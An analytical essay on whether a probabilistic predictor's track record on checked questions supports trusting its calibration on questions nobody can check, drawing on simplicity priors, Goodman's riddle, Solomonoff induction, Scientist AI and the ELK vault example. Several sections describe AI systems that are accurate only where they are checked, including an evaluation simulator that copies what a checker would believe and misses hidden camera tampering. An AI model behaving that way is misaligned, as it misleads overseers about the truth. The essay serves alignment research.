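# Simplicity and counting arguments for trusting a predictor's calibration on questions nobody can check

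## What is being inferred, and why the track record cannot settle it

A probabilistic predictor is a system that takes a question and returns a probability for each possible answer. Weather services and banks have long used narrow ones, and some AI researchers now want to build a general one that could assign a probability to almost any statement in plain language. People usually judge such systems by their calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match the observed frequencies. If a predictor is well calibrated, about 90% of the claims it gives a 90% probability turn out to be true. Checking this requires knowing the outcomes. For many questions nobody knows them, so people who rely on the predictor must decide how far a good record on other questions applies to these.

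Suppose a predictor gave a probability of 90% to each of 100 claims that people later checked, and 90 of them were true. It now gives 90% to the claim that a long-dead minister meant to keep a promise made in a letter, and no archive will ever settle whether he did. Because of sampling error, the 100 checks are compatible with a true frequency anywhere from about 84% to 96%. Ten thousand checks would narrow that range to within about half a point either way, but only for the sort of question that people check.

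Two terms will recur. A checked question is one whose answer somebody has compared with the truth, or with a judge's verdict, in training or testing. An uncheckable question is one whose answer the people relying on the predictor cannot compare with the truth. (Plenty of questions are neither, since nobody has checked them yet but somebody could.)

### What calibration requires

Write X for a question, p(X) for the number the predictor returns, and Y for the truth of the claim, 1 if true and 0 if false. By the standard definition, which Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, set out, a predictor is perfectly calibrated if, for every value q that it ever returns,

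Pr(Y = 1 | p(X) = q) = q.

The left side is a frequency over some population of questions, so a predictor is calibrated only relative to a population. The formula requires only that the claims have truth values, not that anyone know Y. It therefore makes sense to ask whether a predictor is calibrated on uncheckable questions, even though nobody can compute the answer.

Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, gives a version of calibration for finite sets, in which the predictions should add up to the number of events that occur. If a hundred predictions are each 0.9, then 90 of the events should occur. Calibration in this sense fixes how many of the events will happen but not which ones. A single 90% prediction about the minister's letter is therefore right or wrong only as part of a set of similar claims. Gopalan and Hu add that two calibrated predictors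 can give the same day a 60% and a 30% chance of rain without contradiction, because they group the days differently.

Calibration is a weaker property than accuracy. A predictor that ignores the question and always returns the base rate, the overall share of claims that are true, is perfectly calibrated. *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]* (2026) uses such a predictor as its example of a calibrated forecast that carries no information. Calibration does justify acting on the numbers as they stand. Suppose carrying an umbrella on a dry day is a loss of 0.1 and going without one in the rain is a loss of 0.9. With the best possible forecast, one should carry the umbrella whenever the chance of rain is at least 10%. Gopalan and Hu point out that the same rule is still best when the forecast is merely calibrated and there is nothing else to go on. But this guarantee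 can be of little use. If one action in a thousand is harmful, a predictor that returns 0.1% for every action is calibrated and will never stop the harmful one.

Good average calibration can also hide large errors on particular kinds of questions. Suppose a predictor assigns 90% to 900 claims of one kind and 100 of another, and 855 of the first kind are true but only 45 of the second. It is perfectly calibrated overall, since 900 of the 1,000 claims are true, but the true frequencies for the two kinds are 95% and 45%. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) found a similar disparity in the language model LLaMA3. Its expected calibration error (the average gap between its confidence and its actual rate of correct answers) was 4.6% on questions in English and 23.1% on questions in other languages. The researchers could detect this difference because they had the answers in every language.

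"Calibrated everywhere" must therefore mean calibrated within each kind of question. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) formalizes this idea as multicalibration, which requires a predictor to be approximately calibrated within every group in a given collection. The collection cannot include every possible subset. One subset, for example, contains all the false claims that the predictor rated 90% likely. None of those claims is true, so only a perfect predictor could be calibrated on every subset. The paper therefore limits the requirement to groups that a reasonably small computation can identify without seeing the outcomes. Its algorithm for achieving multicalibration learns from examples labelled with outcomes, and a group of uncheckable questions has no such labels.

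### Two hypotheses and one record

General calibration is the hypothesis that the predictor is calibrated within every kind of question that one can recognise from the question itself, checked or not. Checked-only calibration is a family of hypotheses on which the predictor is calibrated on checked questions but miscalibrated on some others. For example, it might be overconfident only about motives, or it might be an evaluation simulator, a system that answers with what its checker would judge correct. Whether people can check a question is often clear from its wording, so a predictor's behaviour could in principle change at exactly that boundary.

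Call general calibration G, the rival family C and the checked record D. Bayes' rule gives the odds after seeing the record:

P(G | D) / P(C | D) = [P(D | G) / P(D | C)] × [P(G) / P(C)].

The first factor on the right is the ratio of the probabilities that the two hypotheses give to the record. Under both, checked claims assigned 90% are true nine times in ten, so the chance of exactly 90 successes in 100 is about 13% either way, and the factor is 1. An observer who began at three to one in favour of general calibration therefore stays at three to one, and ten thousand more successful checks would not change those odds.

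A track record is strong evidence against predictors that fail on questions people can check. The same hundred checks favor a calibrated predictor by a factor of more than 100,000 over one that is overconfident everywhere, whose 90% claims are true only 70% of the time. The record would also be evidence about the remaining questions if the checked ones were a random sample of all questions, but a sample of checked questions cannot include an uncheckable one. The frequencies alone do not shift the odds between a predictor that is calibrated everywhere and one that is calibrated only on checkable questions, though other evidence, such as a look at the predictor's internal workings, might.

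The choice between the hypotheses therefore depends on their prior odds, which also affect the probability a user should act on. Suppose an observer gives general calibration a probability of 0.7 and thinks that, if a rival hypothesis holds instead, about half of the uncheckable claims the predictor puts at 90% are true. The observer should then expect 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 50%, or 78%, of those claims to be true.

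A predictor's training often uses the checks on its answers to select the system that results. The boundary between checked and unchecked questions is then part of the predictor's causal history, which makes it a more plausible place for behaviour to change than a line drawn at random. Every inductive inference goes beyond its data, but many everyday ones lack this problem. People trust the next loaf of bread before anyone has tried it, for example, but that loaf will soon be tested, and bakers do not bake differently for loaves that will be tested.

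The question matters in practice because of Scientist AI, a design that Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* as an alternative to AI agents, which plan and act towards goals. Its world model generates theories to explain the data, weighted by fit and simplicity. Its inference machine takes a question and a candidate answer and returns the answer's probability, averaged over those theories. *The Case for Scientist AI*, from LawZero, where Yoshua Bengio is scientific director, gives the example of an output of 0.05 for the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030. That statement can eventually be checked, but contested claims enter the training data only as records of who said what, and their truth is a latent variable, which the system must estimate and never observes. Bengio told the 80,000 Hours podcast that there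 is no ground truth for most topics on which people would want predictions, and gave what people actually want as an example. Scientist AI's first planned use is as a guardrail that estimates the chance that an AI agent's proposed action will cause harm and blocks the action if the chance is too high. Nobody finds out whether a blocked action would have caused harm.

### Where prior odds could come from

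The first proposal is a simplicity prior, a distribution fixed before the evidence that gives more weight to hypotheses with shorter descriptions. Bengio's *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds* describes a form in which a hypothesis whose shortest statement takes L bits has weight proportional to 2^(−L). The number of bits depends on the language in which the hypothesis is stated. When two hypotheses fit the data equally well, their odds are 2 to the power of the difference in length, so a hypothesis that is ten bits shorter is favoured by 1,024 to 1. The argument for general calibration is that a checked-only rival needs additional bits to mark where good behaviour stops and to specify what replaces it. This argument can fail if some rival needs no such boundary in its description. It can also fail because the rivals' weights add up, so 1,024 distinct rivals, each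 ten bits longer, would together weigh as much as general calibration.

A counting argument considers what most of the possibilities look like, without measuring their descriptions. Take 100 uncheckable claims and let the predictor return 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% for each. There are more than 10^104 possible sets of answers. All are compatible with any record on checked questions, but only a minute share are calibrated. By this count, predictors calibrated only on checked questions vastly outnumber those calibrated on unchecked ones too. Counting can also favour the predictor. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) bases a safety bound for Scientist AI on the claim that dangerous predictors are a tiny fraction of all predictors. The result depends on what one counts and on giving each possibility equal weight, which is itself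 a choice of prior.

Two distributions are easy to confuse here. One is an observer's prior over hypotheses about a finished predictor, which describes the observer's opinion, before looking at the record, of how likely each hypothesis is, such as that the predictor is calibrated everywhere. The other is the inductive bias of the training process, its tendency to pick some functions over others that fit the training data equally well. This bias is a fact about a machine-learning procedure, and people can study it by experiment.

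Confidence that a predictor is generally calibrated should depend on how it was trained, because it is generally calibrated only if training produced a function with that property. An observer who knew the training process completely would consider the training runs that fit the track record, and set the probability of general calibration equal to the share of them that end in a generally calibrated function. Suppose the observer learns that training always produces a system that answers checked questions well and returns 99% for everything else. "Calibrated everywhere" is still a short phrase, but its shortness is then no reason to believe it. If training instead strongly favours functions that apply one rule to all questions, the observer has reason for confidence. An appeal to simplicity therefore depends on an empirical premise about training, and so does a counting argument, since the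 possibilities deserve equal weight only if training is about equally likely to reach them.

Scientist AI contains another prior, the one inside the predictor. In Bengio and colleagues' notation, P₀ is the prior over statements about the world that the predictor should update on its data, μ is the distribution over predictors at random initialisation, and ν describes which predictors training yields. A preference for simplicity in P₀ ranks theories about, for example, smoking and cancer. It does not by itself determine which predictor training yields, and it shapes the outputs only so far as training gets close to the intended Bayesian answer. Even a predictor that gave exactly that answer could be miscalibrated, since Bengio and colleagues grant that the answer can be mistaken if the prior is bad or the data too thin. Their use of "honest" allows for such error.

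### Why the predictor's own confidence is no evidence

Asking the predictor how well calibrated it is would not help, for a reason given in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (Dawid, 1982). Dawid considered a forecaster who each day gives a probability for some event on the next day, having learned how all the earlier forecasts turned out. The forecaster is coherent, meaning that the probabilities obey the laws of probability, so no combination of bets at those odds is guaranteed to lose. Someone then picks a test set of days by any rule that does not use the outcomes being forecast, and compares the average forecast on those days with the proportion of events that occurred. Dawid proved that the forecaster must give probability one to the difference shrinking to zero as the test set grows. By the forecaster's own probabilities, each day's error averages out to zero given everything known the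 day before, so the errors cancel over a long run.

The theorem holds for every coherent forecaster. In a comment printed with the paper, the statistician Joseph Kadane described someone who is sure that it will rain on all odd-numbered days and on no even-numbered ones. That person is coherent and so, by the theorem, certain of being calibrated. A reliable forecaster and a bad one would express the same certainty, so hearing it doesn't change the odds between calibration on all questions and calibration only on the checked ones, for the same reason that the checked record doesn't.

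Dawid thought the result damaging to the theory of coherence, because it obliges a forecaster to dismiss any evidence of miscalibration, however strong. Dawid doubted that any coherent distribution could be immune to miscalibration, and Oakes (1985) proved that none exists. Dawid's preferred solution was to treat one's own probabilities like the output of a constructed statistical system, using them tentatively and modifying or discarding them once they clearly conflict with reality. This advice is sound for weather forecasts, but on uncheckable questions no conflict with reality can appear to prompt the revision.

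Dawid's forecaster also learns every outcome before making the next forecast, which is impossible when the questions are uncheckable. *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (Kadane and Lichtenstein, 1982) shows that without this feedback, a coherent forecaster expects to be calibrated on a set of events it treats as interchangeable only if it also considers them independent. Suppose it gives 90% to a theory and to each of 100 claims that are all true if the theory is true and all false otherwise. The frequency of true claims will be either 100% or 0%, so the forecaster knows in advance that it will not be 90%. Scientist AI is prone to such dependence because Bengio and colleagues want one unobserved fact to explain what many different sources have said. A coherent predictor should therefore not expect its probabilities to match the frequencies on a large share of the questions that matter most.

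## Measuring how much simpler "calibrated everywhere" is

Comparing the lengths of two hypotheses requires writing both in the same form. Let g be a rule that takes any question and returns a calibrated probability. A checked-only rival can consist of g plus an exception, which needs a test that picks out some of the uncheckable questions and a rule for changing g's answers to them. For example, the exception could square the odds if the question is about somebody's motives. When g returns 90%, or odds of 9 to 1, this rival returns odds of 81 to 1, or 98.8%. Only 90% of the claims about motives that it rates at 98.8% are true, so it is overconfident about them. It gives the same answers as g on weather, chemistry and everything else that people check.

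### The odds against a single exception

Suppose the language has 131,072 (2^17) tests, each marking off some kind of question, and eight rules for distorting an answer. Naming a test takes 17 bits and naming a rule takes 3, so the exception adds 20 bits. If g takes L bits, the prior odds are

2^(−L) / 2^(−(L+20)) = 2^20 = 1,048,576.

An observer with this prior puts the odds against the rival at about a million to one, and the checked record does not change those odds. The length of g cancels, which helps because nobody knows it. For a real predictor, g could be billions of bits long.

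In their 2025 proposal for Scientist AI, Bengio and colleagues make a similar argument about the theories inside the world model. They worry that a theory might explain the data and also contain hidden goals, but argue that specifying such goals takes extra bits, many more than ten if the goals are elaborate, and so lowers the theory's prior. They add that the extra machinery would probably make the theory worse at predicting real data. An exception about uncheckable questions incurs only the penalty for length, because it changes no answer that anyone compares with data.

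### Adding up the exceptions

The million-to-one odds compare g with a single exception named in advance. General calibration fails if any exception holds, so g must be compared with the whole family of exceptions. With 131,072 tests and eight distortions, there are 1,048,576 possible exceptions, each with 1/1,048,576 of g's weight. Their combined weight equals g's, so the odds in g's favor fall to even.

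The result does not depend on these particular numbers. It holds for any efficient prefix-free code, meaning a code in which no complete description is the beginning of another, so that it is always clear where a description ends. In every such code the sum of 2^(−length) over all the codewords is at most 1, a fact known as Kraft's inequality, and it is exactly 1 if the code wastes no strings. Now put one bit after g to show whether an exception follows, 0 for "no exceptions" and 1 for "exceptions follow". The rule g alone takes L + 1 bits. With an exception e, whose codeword has length ℓ(e), it takes L + 1 + ℓ(e). Summed over all exceptions, the family's weight is

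Σ 2^(−(L+1+ℓ(e))) = 2^(−(L+1)) × Σ 2^(−ℓ(e)) = 2^(−(L+1)),

which is the weight of g alone. Longer exceptions weigh less individually, but there are more of them. An observer can be almost certain that the predictor does not square the odds on motives in particular, and still think it as likely as not that something is wrong somewhere.

Under this one-bit flag, general calibration has at worst even odds. Many of the exceptions would change answers to questions that people do check, and the record already rules those out. Others would leave the predictor calibrated, such as an exception that replaced g's answers about motives with the base rate, which would only make them less informative. If only a twentieth of the family's weight belongs to exceptions that spoil calibration solely where nobody checks, the odds are about 20 to 1 in favour of general calibration, which is useful but far short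 of a million to one.

The odds also depend on the length of the flag. If a language used seven bits instead of one to open an exception, predictors with exceptions would share 1/128 of the weight and g alone would keep the other 127/128, for odds of 127 to 1. But choosing a seven-bit flag amounts to assuming that only one predictor in 128 has an exception. Sterkenburg (2026) explains in *Solomonoff Induction* that every code corresponds to a probability distribution, with shorter codewords for more probable items, so a hypothesis is simple only relative to a code, just as it is probable only relative to a distribution. Anyone who wants to get the prior odds from description length therefore needs an independent reason for using one code over another.

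A user who cares about only one kind of question, such as questions about motives, can be more optimistic, because only exceptions that cover motives matter to them. If the 131,072 tests marked off separate narrow kinds of question and all had the same weight, only one of them would affect motives, and the user could ignore it. Broad exceptions are more dangerous. If "any question that people cannot check" takes only three bits to name, exceptions with that test have an eighth of the family's weight, and every one of them affects motives along with everything else that is uncheckable. The strength of the simplicity argument depends mostly on how many bits a language needs to name the broad boundaries.

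### A language in which general calibration is the longer hypothesis

The philosopher Nelson Goodman's "new riddle of induction" shows how much can depend on vocabulary. In the version given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Nelson Goodman*, every emerald examined before some time t is green. A thing is "grue" if it is examined before t and is green, or is not examined before t and is blue. The emeralds examined before t are therefore all grue as well as green, so they fit "all emeralds are grue" exactly as well as "all emeralds are green". Yet the two hypotheses imply different colors for the first emerald examined after t.

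Rudolf Carnap suggested excluding predicates from induction if their definitions mention a particular time, which would rule out "grue" but not "green". Goodman replied by introducing "bleen", for things that are blue if examined before t and green otherwise. People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" as their basic words would have to define "green" as "examined before t and grue, or not so examined and bleen", so for them "green" would mention a time. The two vocabularies are symmetric, so no rule about the form of a definition can favour one over the other.

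The same construction works for calibration. Here, a predictor is "biased" if it squares the odds. It is "caliased" on a kind of question if people check that kind and it is calibrated there, or if they cannot check that kind and it is biased there. Swapping "calibrated" and "biased" in this definition gives the definition of "bibrated".

| Hypothesis | With "calibrated" and "biased" as basic words | With "caliased" and "bibrated" as basic words |
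|---|---|---|
| General calibration | Calibrated on every kind | Caliased on checked kinds, bibrated on uncheckable kinds |
| Checked-only calibration (one version) | Calibrated on checked kinds, biased on uncheckable kinds | Caliased on every kind |

In the right-hand column, general calibration is the hypothesis with the exception clause. An observer who assigned weights of 2^(−L) in that language would prefer the checked-only rival, perhaps by a million to one, after seeing the same record. The riddle is also harder here than in Goodman's version, because nobody can ever check the questions on which the two hypotheses disagree. In Goodman's version, somebody can dig up an emerald after t and see that the grue hypothesis is false.

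Goodman drew a related distinction between generalisations that gain support from their instances and ones that don't. Finding that one piece of copper conducts electricity is some reason to think that all copper does, but finding that one man in a room is a third son is no reason to think that the others are. A predictor's calibration might be like either case. If the predictor produces all its answers by weighing evidence in a single way, its calibration on chemistry is evidence of how well calibrated it will be on motives. If training instead removed errors topic by topic, wherever a check exposed them, its calibration on chemistry mainly shows that training corrected its errors there.

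### Solomonoff's prior and the invariance theorem

Ray Solomonoff made the best-known attempt to make description length objective. In 1964 he proposed a prior based on a universal computer, one that can run any program. If the computer is fed random bits from a fair coin, a particular program of L bits turns up with probability 2^(−L). Solomonoff's prior gives a sequence of data the total probability of all the programs that produce it. Sterkenburg explains that the prior can also be written as a weighted average over a very large class of probability models, in which every model has a positive weight and the weights sum to at most 1. Because the prior adds up the weights of all the models that make a given prediction, it includes a large family of rivals even if each of them is long.

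The programs still have to be written for some particular computer. The invariance theorem limits how much the choice can matter. Write K_U(x) for the length of the shortest program that makes computer U produce x. For any two universal computers U and V there is a constant c such that, for every x,

|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c.

This is because V can run any program written for U once it has a program for emulating U, and vice versa. The emulator's length doesn't depend on x. Switching computers therefore changes the length of any description by at most a fixed amount, and advocates of Solomonoff's approach think this makes description length objective to some degree.

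The theorem allows the comparison between g and a rival to vary a great deal. If the rival is 20 bits longer than g on U, then on V the difference can be anything from 20 − 2c to 20 + 2c, because changing computers can lengthen one description by up to c bits and shorten the other by as much. With an emulator of 1,000 bits, the rival could be 1,980 bits shorter than g on V. Translating "calibrated" into "caliased" takes only a few short definitions, but a constant of 20 bits is enough to reverse a 20-bit lead. The value of c also depends on which two computers are chosen. Sterkenburg points out that if the sequence is chosen first and the two computers afterwards, the difference between its complexities on them "can be literally anything".

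Advocates usually reply that enough evidence outweighs the constant, and a theorem supports this. A forecaster's error can be measured by its log loss, which is −log₂ of the probability it gave to what happened. If the weighted average includes a model with weight w, it gives any sequence at least w times the probability that the model gives it, so its total log loss exceeds the model's by at most −log₂ w. If an unfortunate choice of computer gives the best model a weight of only 2^(−1000), the extra loss is at most 1,000 bits in total, or a thousandth of a bit per prediction over a million predictions.

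This guarantee applies to predictions whose outcomes we eventually observe. Suppose g correctly implies that 90% of some set of claims are true, while a rival implies that only half are. Each checked claim would then provide 0.53 bits of evidence for g on average. About 38 checks would overcome a handicap of 20 bits, and about 1,900 would overcome one of 1,000. On uncheckable questions no such evidence accumulates, so nothing offsets the constant that is harmless in ordinary prediction.

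Bengio and colleagues have not settled on a language for Scientist AI. In 2025 they called the choice an important question, and said it was also open whether the Bayesian approach is neutral enough between theories. In their 2026 safety argument, they call for a prior over causal models that is "broad and epistemically neutral" and give a preference for short descriptions as an example. A prior that favors short descriptions can't be neutral between "calibrated" and "caliased", because it must be stated in some vocabulary, and every vocabulary makes one of them shorter.

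### Whether Solomonoff's prior justifies Occam's razor

Agreeing on a language would not settle whether shorter hypotheses in it are more likely to be true. Some computer scientists think Solomonoff's theory answers this question. In the slides *Occam’s data-compressor*, Sterkenburg reduces their argument to two premises: predictors of a certain type prefer simplicity, and these predictors are reliable in essentially every case. The conclusion is that a preference for simplicity is reliable.

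Sterkenburg's article *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor* concludes that the argument cannot justify the razor. On this view, what its supporters call simplicity is better understood as an assumption about the world, "effectiveness", which roughly means that a computable process generates the data. The 2026 paper adds that the proof of reliability requires only that every model in the class gets some positive weight, not that shorter models get more. The proof would therefore still work if one took any thousand models and gave the longest the most weight and the shortest the least. Sterkenburg also shows that many other random sources can replace the fair coin and produce the same class of priors, though without the same simple relationship between probability and program length.

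A defender of Occam's razor can still make the weaker claim that nearly all long hypotheses must have very low weights. This is true of every prior, because the weights sum to at most 1, so no more than 1,000 mutually exclusive hypotheses can each have a weight of 1/1,000 or more. Any language has only finitely many descriptions below a given length and infinitely many above it. But a prior can still give a high weight to any particular hypothesis with a 20-bit exception, and the total weight of all the hypotheses with exceptions can be anything up to 1.

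Because Solomonoff's predictor is not computable, there is also a dispute about whether anyone could use the theory as a standard. Solomonoff described the predictor as a "gold standard" for real systems to approximate. Sterkenburg objects that any computable approximation loses the universal reliability that made the ideal attractive, and that any existing method counts as an approximation if one chooses the right universal computer. He also reports a dilemma from the philosopher Sven Neth. Defenders say that computable approximations solve the problem of computability, and that long-run convergence solves the problem of choosing a computer. But two computable approximations need not converge on the same predictions, so defenders cannot rely on both answers at once.

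Sterkenburg advises accepting that every usable learning method has a restrictive inductive bias, and asking what that bias is and which situations it suits. This seems right for calibration too. Even if Solomonoff's theory did everything its supporters hope, it would show only that a certain predictor does well as outcomes come in, not that training is more likely to produce g than g with an exception.

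### Entrenched words and natural properties

Few people would be tempted to reason with "caliased", and philosophers have tried to explain why they are right not to. Goodman argued that "green" is better entrenched than "grue" because people have based many past predictions on "green" and almost none on "grue". When two hypotheses fit the evidence equally well, he held, we should prefer the one with the better entrenched predicates. "Calibrated" is better entrenched than "caliased", because people have routinely extended the calibration of thermometers, scales and weather forecasts from tested cases to new ones, and nobody has ever made a prediction with "caliased".

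Entrenchment rules out the invented word but leaves some more familiar rivals. People have long observed that experts are overconfident outside their field and that students neglect whatever will not be in the exam. Predicates such as "careless when nobody will check" have figured in many successful predictions about people and institutions, and they describe performance that is good only where it gets checked. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Goodman called a hypothesis nonprojectible if it and a conflicting hypothesis both have support, no counterexamples and cases still to examine, and neither overrides the other. General calibration and "careless when nobody will check" may well be such a pair. Entrenchment is also a record of what people have said, and it is unclear why that should be a guide to what is true of a new kind of machine. Howard Kahane argued in *Nelson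 Goodman's Entrenchment Theory* that the theory fails even as a solution to Goodman's original riddle.

Another reply is that some words pick out real similarities between things and others do not. Green emeralds reflect light in the same way, but green emeralds from before t and blue ones from after it share no such similarity, even though "grue" applies to both. *Goodman's new riddle of induction* (Speaks, 2006) includes this appeal to "unnatural properties" as one of three diagnoses of what is wrong with "grue". The other two are that it refers to time and place and that it violates constraints on how one may define a predicate.

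Applied to a predictor, the reply concerns the process that produces the answers. If the same computation turns evidence into probabilities for chemistry and for motives, then "calibrated on both" describes one fact about the predictor, whereas "caliased" joins two unrelated facts. This is a better reason than entrenchment for setting aside most gerrymandered rivals, because it depends on how the predictor works internally. For the same reason, one cannot tell from English words alone which boundaries are natural. A boundary is natural for a predictor if its internal processing already treats the questions on either side differently, and this is plausibly true of some of the boundaries that would matter most.

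### Boundaries that are cheap to name

An arbitrary exception can take a very long description. Specifying 1,000 questions chosen without any pattern from a million takes about 11,400 bits, and no realistic prior would give such a hypothesis noticeable weight. But exceptions such as "about motives", "after a certain date" and "hard for people to judge" each take only a few words. If a predictor already distinguishes 1,024 features of questions and any of them can serve as the test for an exception, naming one takes 10 bits, and a feature it uses constantly could have an even shorter code.

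A capable predictor would have good reason to represent all three, even if it had no interest in being checked. It needs some representation of motives to predict what people will do or what they will write about one another. It needs dates to make sense of news reports. To predict which exam questions students will get wrong, or which claims experts will keep disputing, it needs some estimate of how hard things are for people to judge.

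A point Bengio makes about the description-length prior supports the same conclusion. Theories already in the human record would have short descriptions, because a description could cite them as if by their index in an encyclopedia of human knowledge. In an encyclopedia with a million entries, a citation takes at most 20 bits. Bengio presents this as an advantage, since it would make the AI less likely to overlook theories that humans have thought of. But any concept in the encyclopedia could be cited just as briefly, including the concepts that separate questions humans can check from questions they can't.

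The odds below assume 24 rivals: three broad tests, each paired with each of the eight distortions. They compare g with one rival and with all 24 together, and leave out every other exception.

| Bits needed to name each test | Odds for g against one rival | Odds for g against all 24 |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 1,048,576 to 1 | about 44,000 to 1 |
| 10 | 8,192 to 1 | about 340 to 1 |
| 7 | 1,024 to 1 | about 43 to 1 |
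| 3 | 64 to 1 | about 2.7 to 1 |

Nobody has measured which row applies to a real predictor. The bottom row would give little comfort to someone using a predictor to block catastrophic actions.

Scientist AI's design excludes the date boundary, one of the three, at least from its theories of the world. Bengio and colleagues require every future variable to share its causal mechanism with some past variable, because the laws of nature do not change over time. A theory in which emeralds turn blue after a date t would break this rule. The requirement is an assumption, though one that most scientists would accept. It applies to the posterior that the predictor is supposed to approximate, so a trained network that approximated it poorly could still treat later dates differently. The network could easily recognise a date, because the records it learns from carry timestamps.

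The design has no matching rule for motives. Bengio and colleagues give agents' intentions, thoughts and beliefs as their examples of unobservable statements, whose probability one can generally only infer. Almost all claims about motives in the training data will be records of what somebody said, which have a different syntax from direct measurements, the outputs of computations and proven statements. A predictor that tracks which sorts of claim ever appear as direct observations would therefore have a fairly good test for which sorts people can check.

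Bengio and colleagues argue that an exception would add more bits than the words needed to state it. The latent truth of a claim X has to help explain many records at once, including paraphrases, translations and measurements. If "X is true" had a divergent hidden meaning inside the predictor, that meaning would take extra bits to describe and would explain those records less well, so it would have to make up for both losses. The second loss could be large. A hidden meaning that added only a hundredth of a bit to the encoding of each of 100,000 records would add 1,000 bits in total, far more than any exception clause in the table.

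This is the strongest argument from description length for general calibration, because it brings in evidence. An uncheckable claim may still have left many traces, and a predictor that was wrong about the claim would predict those traces badly. The argument is weaker for claims that have left few traces. If a long-dead minister would have written the same letter whether or not he meant to keep his promise, overconfidence about his intentions doesn't make any record harder to explain. The predictor can also use the correct probability to explain the records and square the odds only when it answers a question. Bengio and colleagues try to prevent this by using the same predictor and the same language for both purposes, so that a separate answering rule would at least need its own clause. They describe their assumptions about meaning as premises that developers should test in any actual system.

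A checked-only predictor can even be shorter than g. The comparison so far has assumed that it contains all of g plus something extra. Suppose instead that g includes 10,000 bits of psychology that affect its answers only on uncheckable questions. A predictor that left out those bits and returned 50% for such questions would be thousands of bits shorter than g and fit the checked record just as well, but it would be miscalibrated unless half of those claims happened to be true. Bengio and colleagues similarly expect limited computing power to put theories at a great disadvantage if they need calculations irrelevant to the data or to the domains that training focuses on. They present this as a safeguard against hidden plans, but it could equally penalise careful reasoning about questions that nobody checks. A predictor that does not contain g at all, such as a system that only predicts the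 checker's verdict, can also be simpler than g.

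## A simple rival that predicts the checker's verdict

The argument from extra bits works only against rivals that add an exception clause to a calibrated rule. An evaluation simulator uses a single rule on every topic: it answers with what its checker would judge correct, so it is wrong wherever the checker would be wrong. Because this rule has no exception clause, we can't assume it is longer than the calibrated rule and have to compare their lengths directly.

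### Eliciting latent knowledge

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) introduced this rival with the example of a vault that protects a diamond. An AI system operates the vault's defences. Part of the system is a model that predicts what a security camera will show next, given the camera's video so far and a planned sequence of actions. Some plans are too complicated for people to follow, and one of them might end with a thief taking the diamond after tampering with the camera so that it still shows the diamond in place. To predict the false picture accurately, the model must represent the tampering somewhere in its computation. Eliciting latent knowledge is the problem of training the system to report such facts when people ask.

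An obvious method is to add a component that reads the model's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People can train it on easy cases, in which a weak AI runs the vault and people would notice any tampering. Christiano and colleagues describe two components that would both answer every easy case correctly. A "direct translator" converts what the model represents about the room into human terms. A "human simulator", which is an evaluation simulator whose checker is a person, answers with what a person would believe after seeing the video and the actions.

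Suppose that both return a probability that the diamond is still there. Their answers might look like this:

| What happens | What the checker sees | Honest answer | Evaluation simulator's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | A diamond | 99% | 99% |
| A thief takes it in full view | An empty pedestal | 1% | 1% |
| A thief takes it after fixing the camera | A diamond | 1% | 99% |

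If hidden thefts never occur in training, the simulator and the direct translator have identical training records. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* illustrates the difference between them with two worlds that look the same on camera. The simulator must give the same answer in both, while the direct translator can give different answers.

Let Y be the truth of a claim, as before, and let E be the checker's verdict on it, 1 for true and 0 for false. An honest predictor returns its estimate of Pr(Y = 1) given the information it has, and an evaluation simulator returns its estimate of Pr(E = 1). A well-informed simulator is perfectly calibrated about verdicts, so it is calibrated about the truth wherever the verdicts are right. But if it returns 99% for "the diamond is still there" in 100 cases where a theft was hidden from the checker, the claim is false in all 100.

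### Which of the two is simpler

Building on work with Christiano, Hubinger (2021) compared the complexity of honesty and mimicry in *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, using two programs. Both use a world model W to turn an input, such as the vault's video, into basic facts, and then deduce further statements from those facts. The programs differ only in the final map from the deduced statements to an English answer. The honest map, f₊, translates the question into the internal logic, finds the answer there and translates it back. The mimicking map, f₋, searches the deduced statements for one about what a person would say in reply to the question, and copies the reply.

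If both programs fit the training data perfectly, the data do not separate them and the shared parts cancel. Under a simplicity prior the odds are then

P(honest) / P(mimic) = 2^(K(f₋ | W) − K(f₊ | W)),

where K(f | W) is the number of extra bits it takes to specify the map f once W is available.

Taken alone, f₋ is shorter than f₊ because it can treat "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" as a string of characters that somebody will respond to, while f₊ must fully specify how English corresponds to the internal statements. Suppose f₊ takes 5,000 bits and f₋ takes 500. If W offered no help, the prior would favour f₋ by 2^4,500 to 1.

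But if W contains people, the honest map can reuse W's information about English, because a model that can predict what a guard will say about the diamond must hold a good deal of it. Hubinger thought it very plausible that this would eliminate all the honest map's extra bits. In the example, the honest map would then also take 500 bits, and the odds would be even. Mimicry also needs a small number of bits of its own, because f₋ must specify whose answer to copy. Picking out one person among eight billion takes about 33 bits, or fewer if W already gives the checker a prominent place.

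Hubinger describes two cases in which the honest map would still be more complex. In one, W models people at the level of neurons. It can predict that the guard will say "yes" without any part of it specifying what the word "diamond" refers to, so f₊ has nothing to reuse. In the other, W contains the procedure by which the guard gets from what he sees to what he says, including human errors. The shortest way to build f₊ might then be to copy that procedure, and the resulting "honest" map would behave just like f₋, trusting the camera if the guard never suspects it.

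If a single evaluation simulator has the same prior weight as the honest program, the probability of general calibration cannot exceed one half, however little weight all the exception clauses have. A difference of only 20 bits in length would change the odds from even to about a million to one in favor of whichever is shorter. An observer who has no idea which map is shorter should also end up near one half, so the appeal to simplicity doesn't help them.

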